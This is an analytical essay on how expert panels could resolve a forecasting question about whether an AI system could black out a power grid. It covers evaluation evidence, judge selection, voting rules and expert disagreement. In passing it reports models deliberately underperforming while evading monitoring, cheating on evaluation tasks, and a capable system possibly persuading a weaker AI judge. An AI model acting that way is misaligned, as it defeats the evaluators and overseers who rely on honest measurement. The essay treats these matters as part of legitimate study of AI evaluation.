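Many of these numbers are arbitrary, and another writer could reasonably choose $10 million or six months. That does little harm as long as forecasters know the numbers before they forecast. Whether the question assumes safeguards are on or off matters more. With safeguards off, the question is about the most dangerous system in existence, which is useful to someone deciding how securely developers should store their models. Someone deciding whether a company may release a model to the public should ask about that model with safeguards on.

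The required success rate is easy to confuse with a panellist's credence. Suppose one panellist is certain that the best system would succeed in 45% of its attempts. They should give Yes a credence of zero, because 45% is below the required half. A second panellist thinks there is a 40% chance that the best system would succeed in 90% of its attempts, and a 60% chance that it would never succeed. Their expected success rate is lower, at 36%, but they should give Yes a credence of 40%.

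### A precise test that nobody runs

Even a harmless, precisely specified test may never be run. A question might name a benchmark, a budget and a passing score, but nobody may run the benchmark before the deadline, even if everyone agrees that an existing system would have passed. The organisers of the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, an early plan for a standing panel, gave this as one reason for having judges.

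Jacob Pfau, a Manifold user, planned for an unused capability when he created the market *Will an AI system out-perform the Metaculus community prediction before 2026?* If no AI system did so, and nobody reported a negative result in the last quarter of 2025, the market would resolve to Pfau's own credence that an existing system could have done it. He would assume that one engineer had four months to fine-tune an AI built before 2026 and write software around it. To out-perform the community, the AI would need a better average Brier score across all binary questions on Metaculus. Pfau promised not to trade in the market.

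This fallback rewards traders for thinking about what AI could do, even if nobody builds the forecasting system. It also limits how much effort can go into drawing out the ability, a limit that many capability questions leave unspecified. The condition still sets no computing budget. A phrase about beating the community on "at least 50% of the questions" also confused one trader, and Pfau agreed that he had not specified which types of question he meant.

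The rule about negative results is harder to defend, because a failed attempt in the last quarter of 2025 would apparently have stopped Pfau from using his credence even if the engineer had done a poor job.

### Why a success counts for more than a failure

A system that carries out an attack under the stated conditions must be capable of it, but a system can fail for many reasons unrelated to its ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against treating a single failed test item as evidence of a missing capability, because the model may have had an unlucky run, misread an ambiguous instruction or given a correct answer that the marking software couldn't read. The test may be out of date. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which would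 be a poor way to test a system designed to work on its own for hours. A system may also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

Repeating a test does not correct a flaw in its setup. Suppose a panellist starts with a 30% credence that a system meets the 50% success rate, and thinks there is an even chance that the evaluators' setup would hide the ability completely. After ten failures, their credence should fall to about 18%, and it should stay there after a hundred failures with the same setup, because the remaining doubt is about the setup. If they had been certain that the setup was good, ten failures would have brought their credence below 0.1%.

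Successes also need checking, because the system may have seen the solution during training or cheated. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

A few genuine successes may also be too few to establish the required rate. A system with a true success rate of 40% has about a one-in-six chance of succeeding at least six times in ten attempts, so the replica-grid result does not prove a rate of 50%. Similarly, a single real blackout would prove only that the rate was above zero, but the full question still counts it as Yes because it would be absurd to resolve the question as No after an AI had blacked out a city.

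### Evidence from attacks, simulations and tests

Evidence is more useful to the panel when it reproduces more of the question's conditions. Real incidents are the most useful because they involve real defenders. July's attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can get past some real defences, but stealing or altering data is very different from keeping the power off while engineers try to restore it. Incidents short of a blackout would raise a panellist's credence without settling the question. An incident after the deadline might also show what an earlier system could do.

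AISI runs some of the best-documented full simulations. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps across all ten. The model did not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which is closer to an attack on a grid because it involves technology that controls physical equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial controls, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking them.

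By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. It finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten. A panel that had treated April's failure as evidence that the model lacked the capability would have been wrong about the newer checkpoint within weeks.

These results show that the models can carry out long attacks without step-by-step guidance. AISI gave them network access at the start, so the results do not show that they could get in unaided. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. But the models were still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced more successes.

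Component tests check one part of an attack at a time. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Multiplying the success rates for each step gives the chance that a whole attack succeeds only if the steps are independent. They probably are not, since a model that lacks a skill will fail wherever that skill is needed. If they were independent, an attack with 32 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, would succeed 19% of the time.

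*Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, describes a model from educational testing that deals with this. A test-taker who has every skill an item requires answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip, while someone who is missing even one of them answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess. For the power-cut question, expert hacking might help very little if the system doesn't know how to stop engineers from restoring the supply.

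Evaluators can find out which part is missing by supplying the earlier parts. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) compares a model's unaided performance on a task with its performance when given correct answers to the steps the task depends on. AISI could have done something similar in April by giving Mythos Preview access to the industrial section of "Cooling Tower". A success there would have shown skill with industrial controls, but not whether the model could get that far alone.

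In controlled trials of human uplift, researchers measure how much AI helps people by randomly assigning participants to attempt a task with or without an AI system and comparing the results. These trials are the best evidence for a question about what criminals could achieve with AI, but the power-cut question excludes human help, so even a large benefit would be indirect evidence. Similarly, a developer can find that a model gives skilled attackers significant help and, without contradiction, judge that it has not crossed a threshold that requires more.

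### What developers' own judgements are worth

A developer's judgement comes last because it is a conclusion drawn from other evidence, which the panel should ask to see. It can still be valuable if the developer has run tests that nobody else could.

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" capabilities in Astra. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower "high" level. On 1 September, after further tests, it announced that Astra had reached the critical threshold. The August statement meant only that the evidence did not rule out critical capabilities, so a panel should not have treated it as a Yes.

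A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, or if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

Most of the evidence in *Path to Astra* concerns finding and exploiting flaws. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system. OpenAI notes that its published benchmark results reflect special access for cyber defenders, so they do not show what an ordinary user could do.

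This suggests that Astra could manage some difficult parts of an attack on a grid. But skill at exploiting flaws is enough to reach the critical level, so the label does not establish that Astra could carry out a complete attack. The label also doesn't include a success rate.

Outsiders may also distrust a developer's account of its own model. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative costing more than $100 million to secure important software, and sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). A panel can address this distrust by examining the tests directly, if the developer allows it.

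### How much outsiders are allowed to see

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and staff, depending on what each evaluation needs.

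The agreements are narrower than the promise. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. The newsletter thezvi reports that Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged this was less than METR had proposed. Goodfire is examining the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

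OpenAI also controls many of the conversations. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, but they may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

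This is still more than outsiders usually get. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. But even the new agreements would give a panel judging the power-cut question little direct help, because they concentrate on how models behave and whether safeguards work. None of the four assessments sets out to measure how well a model could attack a grid.

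Limited access also makes a No answer harder to establish than a Yes. The panel could reach Yes after seeing convincing tests of a single developer's system. To be confident of No, it would need to know about the strongest unreleased systems at every developer that might have built one with the capability, including developers that give outsiders no access.

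## Appointing the judges and fixing their decision rule

The full power-cut question has eight conditions about the attack but only one sentence about the panel. Suppose nine people study the evidence and five conclude that a capable system existed. The verdict is Yes if a simple majority is enough, but No if a Yes needs two-thirds. A Yes might also be open to challenge if one of the five owns shares in an AI developer. Forecasters need to know these rules in advance because their scores depend on the verdict.

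### Panels that already exist

Several organisations have designed panels for questions like this, but few verdicts are known. The AI Forecasting Resolution Council began as a trial service for any forecasting project that needed a ruling. Its organisers wanted at least five AI researchers, and possibly 20 or more later, to meet about once a quarter and settle a batch of questions by majority vote. Members would receive a symbolic fee and not have to justify their votes. It is unclear whether the council ever settled a question.

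The long list of AI questions from 2023 uses the idea more loosely. Many of its questions ask for a council's best estimate of a number, such as the amount of computation used in the largest training run to date. *AI safety forecasting questions* concedes that this works only if a council is willing to make the effort, and nobody seems to have convened one.

Metaculus reserves its Resolution Councils for its most important questions. Other disputes go to the site's administrators, who can clarify the wording, annul the question or correct an answer they have already given. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many questions the councils have settled.

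The largest of these panels is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. LEAP also surveys 60 superforecasters (generalists with top records on earlier, checkable questions) and 1,400 members of the public.

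LEAP mainly collects forecasts and settles them with outside data where it can, but the panel's own later answers will settle some questions. At the end of 2030, for example, panellists will choose which of three descriptions best matches the progress of AI. For AGI, more than half of them must agree that it exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for them as a system that is on sale, costs at most five times as much as equivalent human labour, and beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

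The panel votes from the first three surveys are due at the end of 2030, so LEAP has no record yet as a judge. The institute originally planned to run the surveys for only three years, so it will have to extend the project or call the panellists back to get those votes.

### Who counts as an expert

LEAP's recruiters looked for prominent people whom policymakers would likely consult, using signs such as citation counts, highly rated conference papers and jobs at leading companies. That makes sense for a project about what leading experts believe, but a highly cited computer scientist may know nothing about restarting a power station.

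The AI Forecasting Resolution Council set a lower bar: a technical background in AI at the level of a PhD student or above. It also wanted members from different organisations and fields who understood that a question's literal wording can differ from its intent. That understanding is useful on any panel, but the council's criteria would not have led it to appoint a grid engineer either. For the power-cut question, the rules should call for practical experience in three areas: testing AI systems on cyberattacks, attacking or defending industrial control systems, and running or restoring a grid.

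The people who accept an invitation may also differ from those who decline. LEAP's recruiters listed about 4,000 people, and 280 of them took part. Murphy and colleagues report that people with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI catastrophe, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. When the researchers reweighted the responses to match each group's share of invitees, the overall results barely changed. That is reassuring about LEAP, but a panel of nine cannot be reweighted this way, because a whole field may have only three representatives.

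### Who appoints them, and when

It is a bad idea to wait until a dispute has begun to appoint the judges, because each side then knows which ruling it needs and can judge every candidate accordingly. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a bet from 2016 about whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish of cultured animal product for less than $100. Near the deadline, at the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling something regularly, and an arbiter came in only then to decide.

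The question's author shouldn't choose the judges alone either, since authors often forecast on their own questions. Metaculus' *Question writing* tells authors not to give themselves or other users the authority to resolve a question. An AI developer has an interest in the outcome, and a campaign group that has spent years warning about attacks on the grid may have one too. A professional body with no position on the question, such as an engineering academy, would be a better choice.

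Naming the judges in 2026 would let forecasters study their views. But by 2029 some of them would have changed jobs, stopped following the field or taken money from a developer, and anyone who wanted to influence them would have had three years to try. If the academy waited until 2029, it could pick people whose opinions on the latest systems were already public.

A lottery avoids most of this. The academy could publish a pool of willing experts before anyone forecasts, then draw the judges at random after forecasting closes. Similarly, the AI Forecasting Resolution Council put no limit on its membership because it could choose at random who voted on each question. Forecasters could examine the pool but wouldn't know which of its members would judge.

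### How many judges

Adding judges reduces the effect of one person's mistake, but it doesn't help much if they all make the same mistake. Suppose each judge estimates the success rate of the best AI system, and each estimate has an error with variance σ². If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, the average of n estimates has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

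m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For nine judges with r = 0.5, the effective number is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8, so they are only about as accurate as two judges whose errors are unrelated. A hundred judges would raise the effective number to 1.98, and it can never exceed 1/r, which is 2. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 would raise it to 3.5 for nine judges, so it is much better to look for judges who would make different mistakes than to add more judges.

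Correlated errors similarly make a majority vote less accurate. If nine judges each have a 70% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. If instead they all rely on the same report half the time and give the same answer, which is still right 70% of the time, the correlation between any two judges is 0.5 and the majority is right only 80% of the time.

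Nobody can know r before a panel has a record, but some causes of correlation are easy to spot. Judges may share an employer, have trained under the same people, or depend on the same developer's account of its own tests. Recruiting from different professions may not help. Murphy and colleagues found few systematic differences between the forecasts of LEAP's four groups of experts. But the forecasts were mostly on broad questions about AI, on which an economist and a computer scientist may have read the same news. A grid engineer and a malware specialist are more likely to catch each other's errors.

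Nine judges, three from each area, seems a reasonable number for the power-cut question. A smaller panel would leave some areas with only one or two judges, and a larger one would cost more without adding much accuracy.

### Judges with money on the answer

Polymarket's disputes show what can happen when judges are free to bet. After an event, somebody proposes an answer and puts up a bond, which they can lose if they are wrong. The answer stands unless someone challenges it within a set period and puts up a bond too. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA tokens vote on it, with one vote per token.

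Some disputes start with a simple error. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* gives the example of a proposer relying on early NASCAR results that officials can still change. The serious disputes are usually about what a rule means, and these have become common. Betmoar, a trading terminal for Polymarket's users, counted more than 1,150 disputed bets in the first months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal.

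The newspaper compared blockchain records with Polymarket accounts over the previous year. Reporters could link at least 60% of active UMA voters to a Polymarket account. In more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the bet they were judging. The ten largest holders cast more than half the votes in most disputes. The true number of conflicted votes could be higher, because reporters couldn't link every anonymous voter to an account. But a voter with a stake may have held too few tokens to affect the outcome, so the figures don't show how many results were wrong.

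UMA says its penalty for voting with the minority pushes people towards the correct outcome. That is true only if voters expect the majority to be correct. Someone who thinks the answer is Yes but expects most tokens to be voted for No will avoid the penalty by voting No. The penalty may also be small compared with what a voter could win from a bet. If a voter stands to win $50,000 from the market and would lose at most $500 for being in the minority, voting for the outcome they bet on is profitable whenever it raises their chance of winning by more than one percentage point.

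The penalty also makes a lopsided result less informative. In one of The Wall Street Journal's examples, 87% of tokens went to the view that a truce between Israel and the Lebanese government counted as a ceasefire with Hezbollah. Many voters may have reached that conclusion independently, but others may have chosen it only to be on the winning side.

The market on Volodymyr Zelensky's suit made these worries famous. According to a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, the market first resolved as Yes, after the BBC and other outlets described his outfit at a NATO summit as a suit, then changed to No after UMA holders disputed that result. Critics suspected that large holders had voted for their own bets. But people without a bet also disagreed about what counts as a suit, so the reversal alone is not evidence of cheating.

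Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the newspaper that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. A Polymarket spokeswoman said that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote, and that the system is transparent and spreads authority instead of giving it to a single decision-maker. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, had earlier admitted that the process was "messy" and promised improvements. The 0.2% figure is relevant to someone betting on an election, but less so to someone forecasting an unused AI capability, because people would dispute that sort of question.

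A UMA voter who calls himself Scout online made a better argument for letting judges bet. He told reporters that he routinely bet on disputes he was judging. He claimed that voters with no money involved spent five minutes at most on research, while bettors had a reason to find the right answer. He has a point about effort, but bettors also have a reason to favor the answer that pays them. Paying judges well for their time, whatever they decide, would motivate them to do the research without giving them a reason to prefer Yes or No.

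Traditional finance uses a similar arrangement for credit default swaps, which pay out if a company or country defaults on its debt. Committees of major market participants vote on whether a default or similar event has occurred. When the committees began in 2009, each had ten dealers and five investment firms, and a decision needed 12 of the 15 votes. If neither side had 12, the question went to outside reviewers. Unlike anonymous token holders, the members are known firms with reputations to protect. But the knowledge of the market that qualifies them to judge also leads them to trade in it, so they may hold the contracts they rule on. a16z crypto reports complaints about secrecy, conflicts of interest and inconsistent decisions.

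The power-cut question has the same difficulty, because the people who know most about unreleased AI systems work for the companies that built them. LEAP includes 20 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia, who may one day vote on whether their own employer has built AGI. In a panel of 339 they could change the result only if it were close, but two or three such people could easily decide the verdict of a panel of nine. Employees of these companies should give evidence to the panel and answer its questions, but not vote.

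People who have forecast on the question shouldn't judge it either. LEAP's panellists are forecasting what the panel will say, so they could improve their own scores by voting for the answer they predicted. Each person has little influence when there are hundreds of votes, but on a small panel, a judge who had forecast 90% could do a lot to make that forecast come true.

### The evidence, and whether the judges confer

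Existing panels allow too little time for a question like this. LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on surveys of five or six questions, about eight minutes per question, and received about $167 per survey. The AI Forecasting Resolution Council expected members to spend two hours settling each batch of questions. Metaculus usually rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Judges of the power-cut question would probably need several days each to read the test reports and question the people who wrote them.

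The judges would also need a file of evidence to start from. Parallel Forecast's *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request* allowed for a briefing to help council members decide. It also required projects to show forecasters the exact wording the judges would receive, a requirement worth copying.

A briefing saves time, but a mistake in it can mislead all nine judges. One remedy is to commission two briefings from different writers, one making the best case for Yes and the other for No, and to attach the original documents. Judges should be free to look for more evidence as long as they share what they find with the other judges. Confidential documents should go to all the judges or none. Otherwise two judges might disagree only because one had seen a test report that the other hadn't.

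If judges discuss the case before forming their own views, a confident speaker can lead the others into the same error, which makes their errors more correlated again. But judges who never talk can't correct each other's misunderstandings. The panel can get most of the benefits of both independence and discussion by having each judge submit an answer and written reasons alone, then meet the others and submit a final answer. Publishing both answers would show who changed their mind.

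### From individual answers to a verdict

Even if the verdict depends on a count of votes, judges should report credences, and a credence above 50% can count as a vote for Yes. Votes alone do not show how confident the judges are. Nine judges who each put Yes at 55% would produce the same unanimous Yes as nine who each put it at 95%. The majority can also differ from the average. If five judges give Yes a credence of 55% and four give it 5%, Yes wins by five votes to four, although the average credence is only 33%.

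The council's organisers called majority vote the only fair method for a question that needs a Yes or a No. Their claim has a mathematical basis in Kenneth May's 1952 proof that majority vote is the only rule for two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single change of mind break a tie.

A simple majority should be enough for a Yes on the power-cut question, even though that verdict would be alarming. A criminal court has good reason to demand more, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. A forecasting panel doesn't punish anyone, so its verdict should be right as often as possible. With a higher bar for Yes, the question could resolve as No even if most judges believed a capable system existed. The choice of threshold can have a large effect. If each of nine judges independently has a 60% chance of voting Yes, a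 simple majority for Yes is 73% likely, but a two-thirds majority is only 48% likely.

The rules must also specify whether a majority means more than half of all the judges on the panel or more than half of those who answer. The number of experts completing LEAP's surveys fell by 23% between the first and the second, so the two thresholds could differ considerably. If seven judges on a panel of nine answer, a Yes majority requires five votes if absent judges count in the total and four if they don't.

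An odd number of judges prevents ties, but one may drop out. The simplest way to settle a tie is to require more than half the answers for Yes, so four against four means No. This favours No slightly, but everyone knows it in advance. Judges shouldn't be able to answer "Not enough evidence", since they can express any degree of doubt as a credence. If judges could abstain, those who found the question hardest would probably do so most often, and the panel would lose their views.

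Some judges will fall ill or resign. Metaculus may choose a suitable replacement for an absent council member, but choosing after the dispute has begun brings back the problems of late appointment. Substitutes drawn in the original lottery are safer. The rules also need to stop judges from resigning tactically. If the question were annulled whenever fewer than seven judges remained, three judges who expected to lose could force an annulment by resigning together. Judges should therefore submit their first answers before they learn how anyone else voted, and the panel should keep the answers of any judge who leaves later.

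### Appeals

A losing trader will nearly always think the judges got it wrong, so an unrestricted right of appeal would lead to an appeal on every valuable question. A second panel would have the same incomplete evidence as the first and no clear advantage in interpreting it.

Appeals should therefore be about whether the panel followed its rules. For example, a judge may have hidden an investment, or an important document may have reached only half the panel. Metaculus will change an answer if it was wrong given the information available at the time. It also sets a higher standard of evidence for complaints about unclear wording that nobody raised while the question was open, which discourages people from saving an objection until they know they have lost.

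Evidence that appears after the cut-off is harder to deal with. Suppose a developer admits in 2031 that it had a capable system in 2028. Reopening the question would make the answer more accurate, but forecasters would never know when their scores were final. It would be better to leave the scores alone and publish the discovery beside the verdict, to help people judge how far to trust future panels.

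### Language models as judges

In an article published by a16z crypto, the political economist Andrew Hall proposes using an AI model to settle prediction markets. A model doesn't own tokens or resign, and it costs very little to consult. The publisher belongs to a venture-capital firm that invests in crypto companies, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal, which relies on a blockchain.

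Under Hall's plan, whoever creates a market chooses an exact version of a model, writes its prompt and specifies its sources of information. A blockchain records these choices so that nobody can change them, and traders can inspect them before they bet. When the market closes, the model reads the sources and its answer determines who gets paid.

Hall accepts that the model will make mistakes. He also warns that people could plant false stories in the sources it reads, or even try to influence its training data years in advance. He argues that the judge's predictability matters more than its perfection, since traders can allow for its known habits. Predictability may be enough to make betting fair, but if traders know that a model tends to dismiss evidence from simulations, the price of the power-cut question will reflect both that habit and what AI systems can do.

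Developers estimate that their AI agents can already settle ordinary questions about current affairs with roughly 95% accuracy, but a person could look up the answers to those questions. The power-cut question has no answer to check against, so nobody could say how often the model was right about similar cases.

Asking several models doesn't solve this. Nine copies of one model will mostly repeat the same errors, and models from different companies have learned from much of the same text. If the correlation between the models' errors were 0.9, nine models would provide only as much information as 1.1 independent judges.

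If the question is about AI, a model chosen in 2026 would be judging systems from late 2028, possibly much more capable ones, using concepts and test methods that did not exist when its training ended. A newer model would understand the evidence better, but traders could not have inspected it beforehand. The companies with the best models may also have built the system being judged. A company can withdraw an old model long before 2029, which would limit the choice to models that outsiders can store and run themselves. The system being judged may also have written some of the evidence, and a capable system might be able to persuade a weaker one.

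Human judges can be fooled too, but they can ask for another test or call an engineer. For now, a language model is more useful as an assistant to the nine judges than as a judge. It could search thousands of pages of test logs, check whether the two briefings quote their sources accurately and point out missing documents.

### A clause for the power-cut question

The following clause could replace the single sentence about the panel in the full question. The pool size and dates are arbitrary, and an academy that could not find 27 suitable people could start with fewer.

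> If no confirmed blackout has settled the question, nine judges decide it under these rules.
>
> 1. Before forecasting opens, an engineering academy with no stake in the answer publishes the names of 27 people who have agreed to serve. Nine have tested AI systems on cyberattacks, nine have attacked or defended industrial control systems, and nine have run or restored a large electricity grid.
> 2. Forecasting closes on 31 December 2028. In January 2029 the academy draws three judges from each group in a public lottery, skipping anyone who has the same employer as a judge already drawn. The remaining names, in the order of the draw, are substitutes for their group.
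> 3. Nobody may serve who has forecast or bet on this question, or who has worked for, taken money from or owned shares in an AI developer since 1 January 2027. Judges must keep to this rule until the verdict is final. They receive the same fee whatever they decide.
> 4. All judges receive the same evidence, which must have been available by 30 June 2029, and two briefings, one arguing for each answer. A judge who finds further evidence that was available by then sends it to the others. No judge may rely on anything the others cannot see.
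> 5. By 31 August 2029, without discussing the case with one another, the judges each submit a credence in Yes and written reasons. They then meet, and by 30 September they each submit a final credence.
> 6. A final credence above 50% counts as a vote for Yes, and any other as a vote for No. The question resolves as Yes if more than half the votes are for Yes. Otherwise, including after a tie, it resolves as No.
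> 7. A substitute replaces any judge who leaves before submitting a first credence. If a judge leaves later, that judge's first credence counts as final. The question is annulled only if fewer than seven judges submit a first credence.
> 8. The academy publishes the verdict with every judge's credences and reasons. For 14 days, anyone may complain that the panel broke these rules, but not that it misread the evidence. If a judge broke rule 3, the academy removes that judge's vote and counts again. If another breach could have changed the verdict, the academy corrects it and the judges submit new final credences.

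## Finding out why the experts disagree

Suppose the nine judges of the power-cut question submit their final credences in September 2029, and five vote Yes while four vote No. The question resolves as Yes, but the count doesn't show why experts who read the same file reached opposite conclusions. They may have understood the question differently, which a short conversation could fix, or they may have brought different expectations about AI to the file, which might change very little even after months of conversation. An organiser should find out the reason after the first credences come in, while the judges still have time to address it.

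### Four sources of a split vote

Disagreements about what a question means are easy to mistake for disagreements about AI. Suppose two experts answer the short version of the power-cut question, which asks only whether a system "could have" cut the electricity. They agree that the best system would succeed in 20% of its attempts, but one votes No because she thinks "could" requires success at least half the time, and the other votes Yes because he thinks 5% is enough. Further tests of the system would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree on its success rate. If the organiser told them both to use the 50% rate from the full question, they would both vote No.

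CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates the problem using a die that has a star on one side and might have one on three others. A person might reasonably answer 1/6 when asked how confident they are that a star will come up, and might answer 4/6 when asked whether one could.

In 2011, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed testing such cases by banning the disputed word and seeing whether people still disagree. The organiser can ask each judge for the system's success rate without using "could" or "capable". If the judges give the same rate but vote differently, they disagree about the wording.

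Disagreements about facts are usually easier to recognise. One judge may believe that the system got into a simulated network without help, while another believes that the testers gave it a password. Checking the test log would settle this.

Judges can also agree on the facts and the wording but start from different assumptions. Suppose a system passes a simulated attack, and two judges think a pass is four times as likely if the answer is Yes as if it is No. By Bayes' rule, both should multiply their odds by four. A judge who started with a credence of 50% ends up at 80%, and one who started at 10% ends up at 31%.

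Finally, judges can weigh the same evidence differently. Suppose two judges both start at 30%. One thinks a pass is six times as likely if the answer is Yes as if it is No, because the attack requires nearly every relevant skill. The other thinks it is only 1.5 times as likely, because nobody in the simulation tried to restore the power. After seeing a pass, they end up at 72% and 39%.

The organiser can ask questions that separate these four cases:

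| Source of disagreement | What to ask each judge | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | What success rate do you expect, and what rate does a Yes require? | A ruling on the wording, preferably before anyone forecasts |
| Facts | Which facts matter most to your answer, and how do you know them? | The missing document or a new test |
| Starting assumptions | How likely was a Yes before you saw the evidence? | A comparison with similar past cases, and a check of whether other starting points would change the verdict |
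| Weight of arguments | How much more likely is this evidence if the answer is Yes? | Written arguments from both sides, and a test whose result the judges predict differently |

The judges should answer the question about starting assumptions before they open the file, because someone who has already reached a conclusion may misremember their starting assumptions to fit it.

Differences in values can also affect votes. A judge who thinks that missing a dangerous system is worse than raising a false alarm may be tempted to report 60% when she believes 40%. The organiser can ask her what probability she would give if nobody were going to act on the verdict.

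Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure how common different kinds of disagreement are. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI into 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them. By this analysis, speakers left about 40% of their definitions unstated, but only 9% of their claims about current facts. This is a good reason to ask judges what they mean even when nobody has complained about the wording.

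The researchers then compared optimists' conclusions with pessimists'. On existential risk, 82% of the pairs of conclusions contradicted each other. Of the underlying disagreements, 40% were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. On AI's effect on human relationships, only 26% of the pairs contradicted each other, so in most pairs both conclusions could have been right.

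These figures depend on language models' guesses about what people left unsaid, although human coders checked a sample of 30 speakers. Unlike judges on a panel, who would all study the same evidence, the podcast guests had no shared file to work from. Still, the results suggest that an organiser should check the judges' facts and also ask them to explain how they think an attack would unfold.

### What months of argument changed

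From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters worked in teams to discuss threats to humanity. They wrote out their reasons, and the organisers offered prizes for good ones. One question was whether AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Hadshar reports a median of 12% among 30 AI experts and 2.13% among 88 superforecasters. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

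Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views.

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the two medians fell from about nine to six, but the difference grew from 1.8 to 5 percentage points. Only 78 superforecasters and about 20 experts answered, and the survey defined extinction less precisely than the tournament had.

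The two groups agreed more about what to do. When the organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, both gave the largest share to reducing AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, so it is unclear which group deserves more trust.

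Some experts may be less worried because they haven't heard the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation. But concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried may read more about safety. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only 10% of the people Field contacted responded and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

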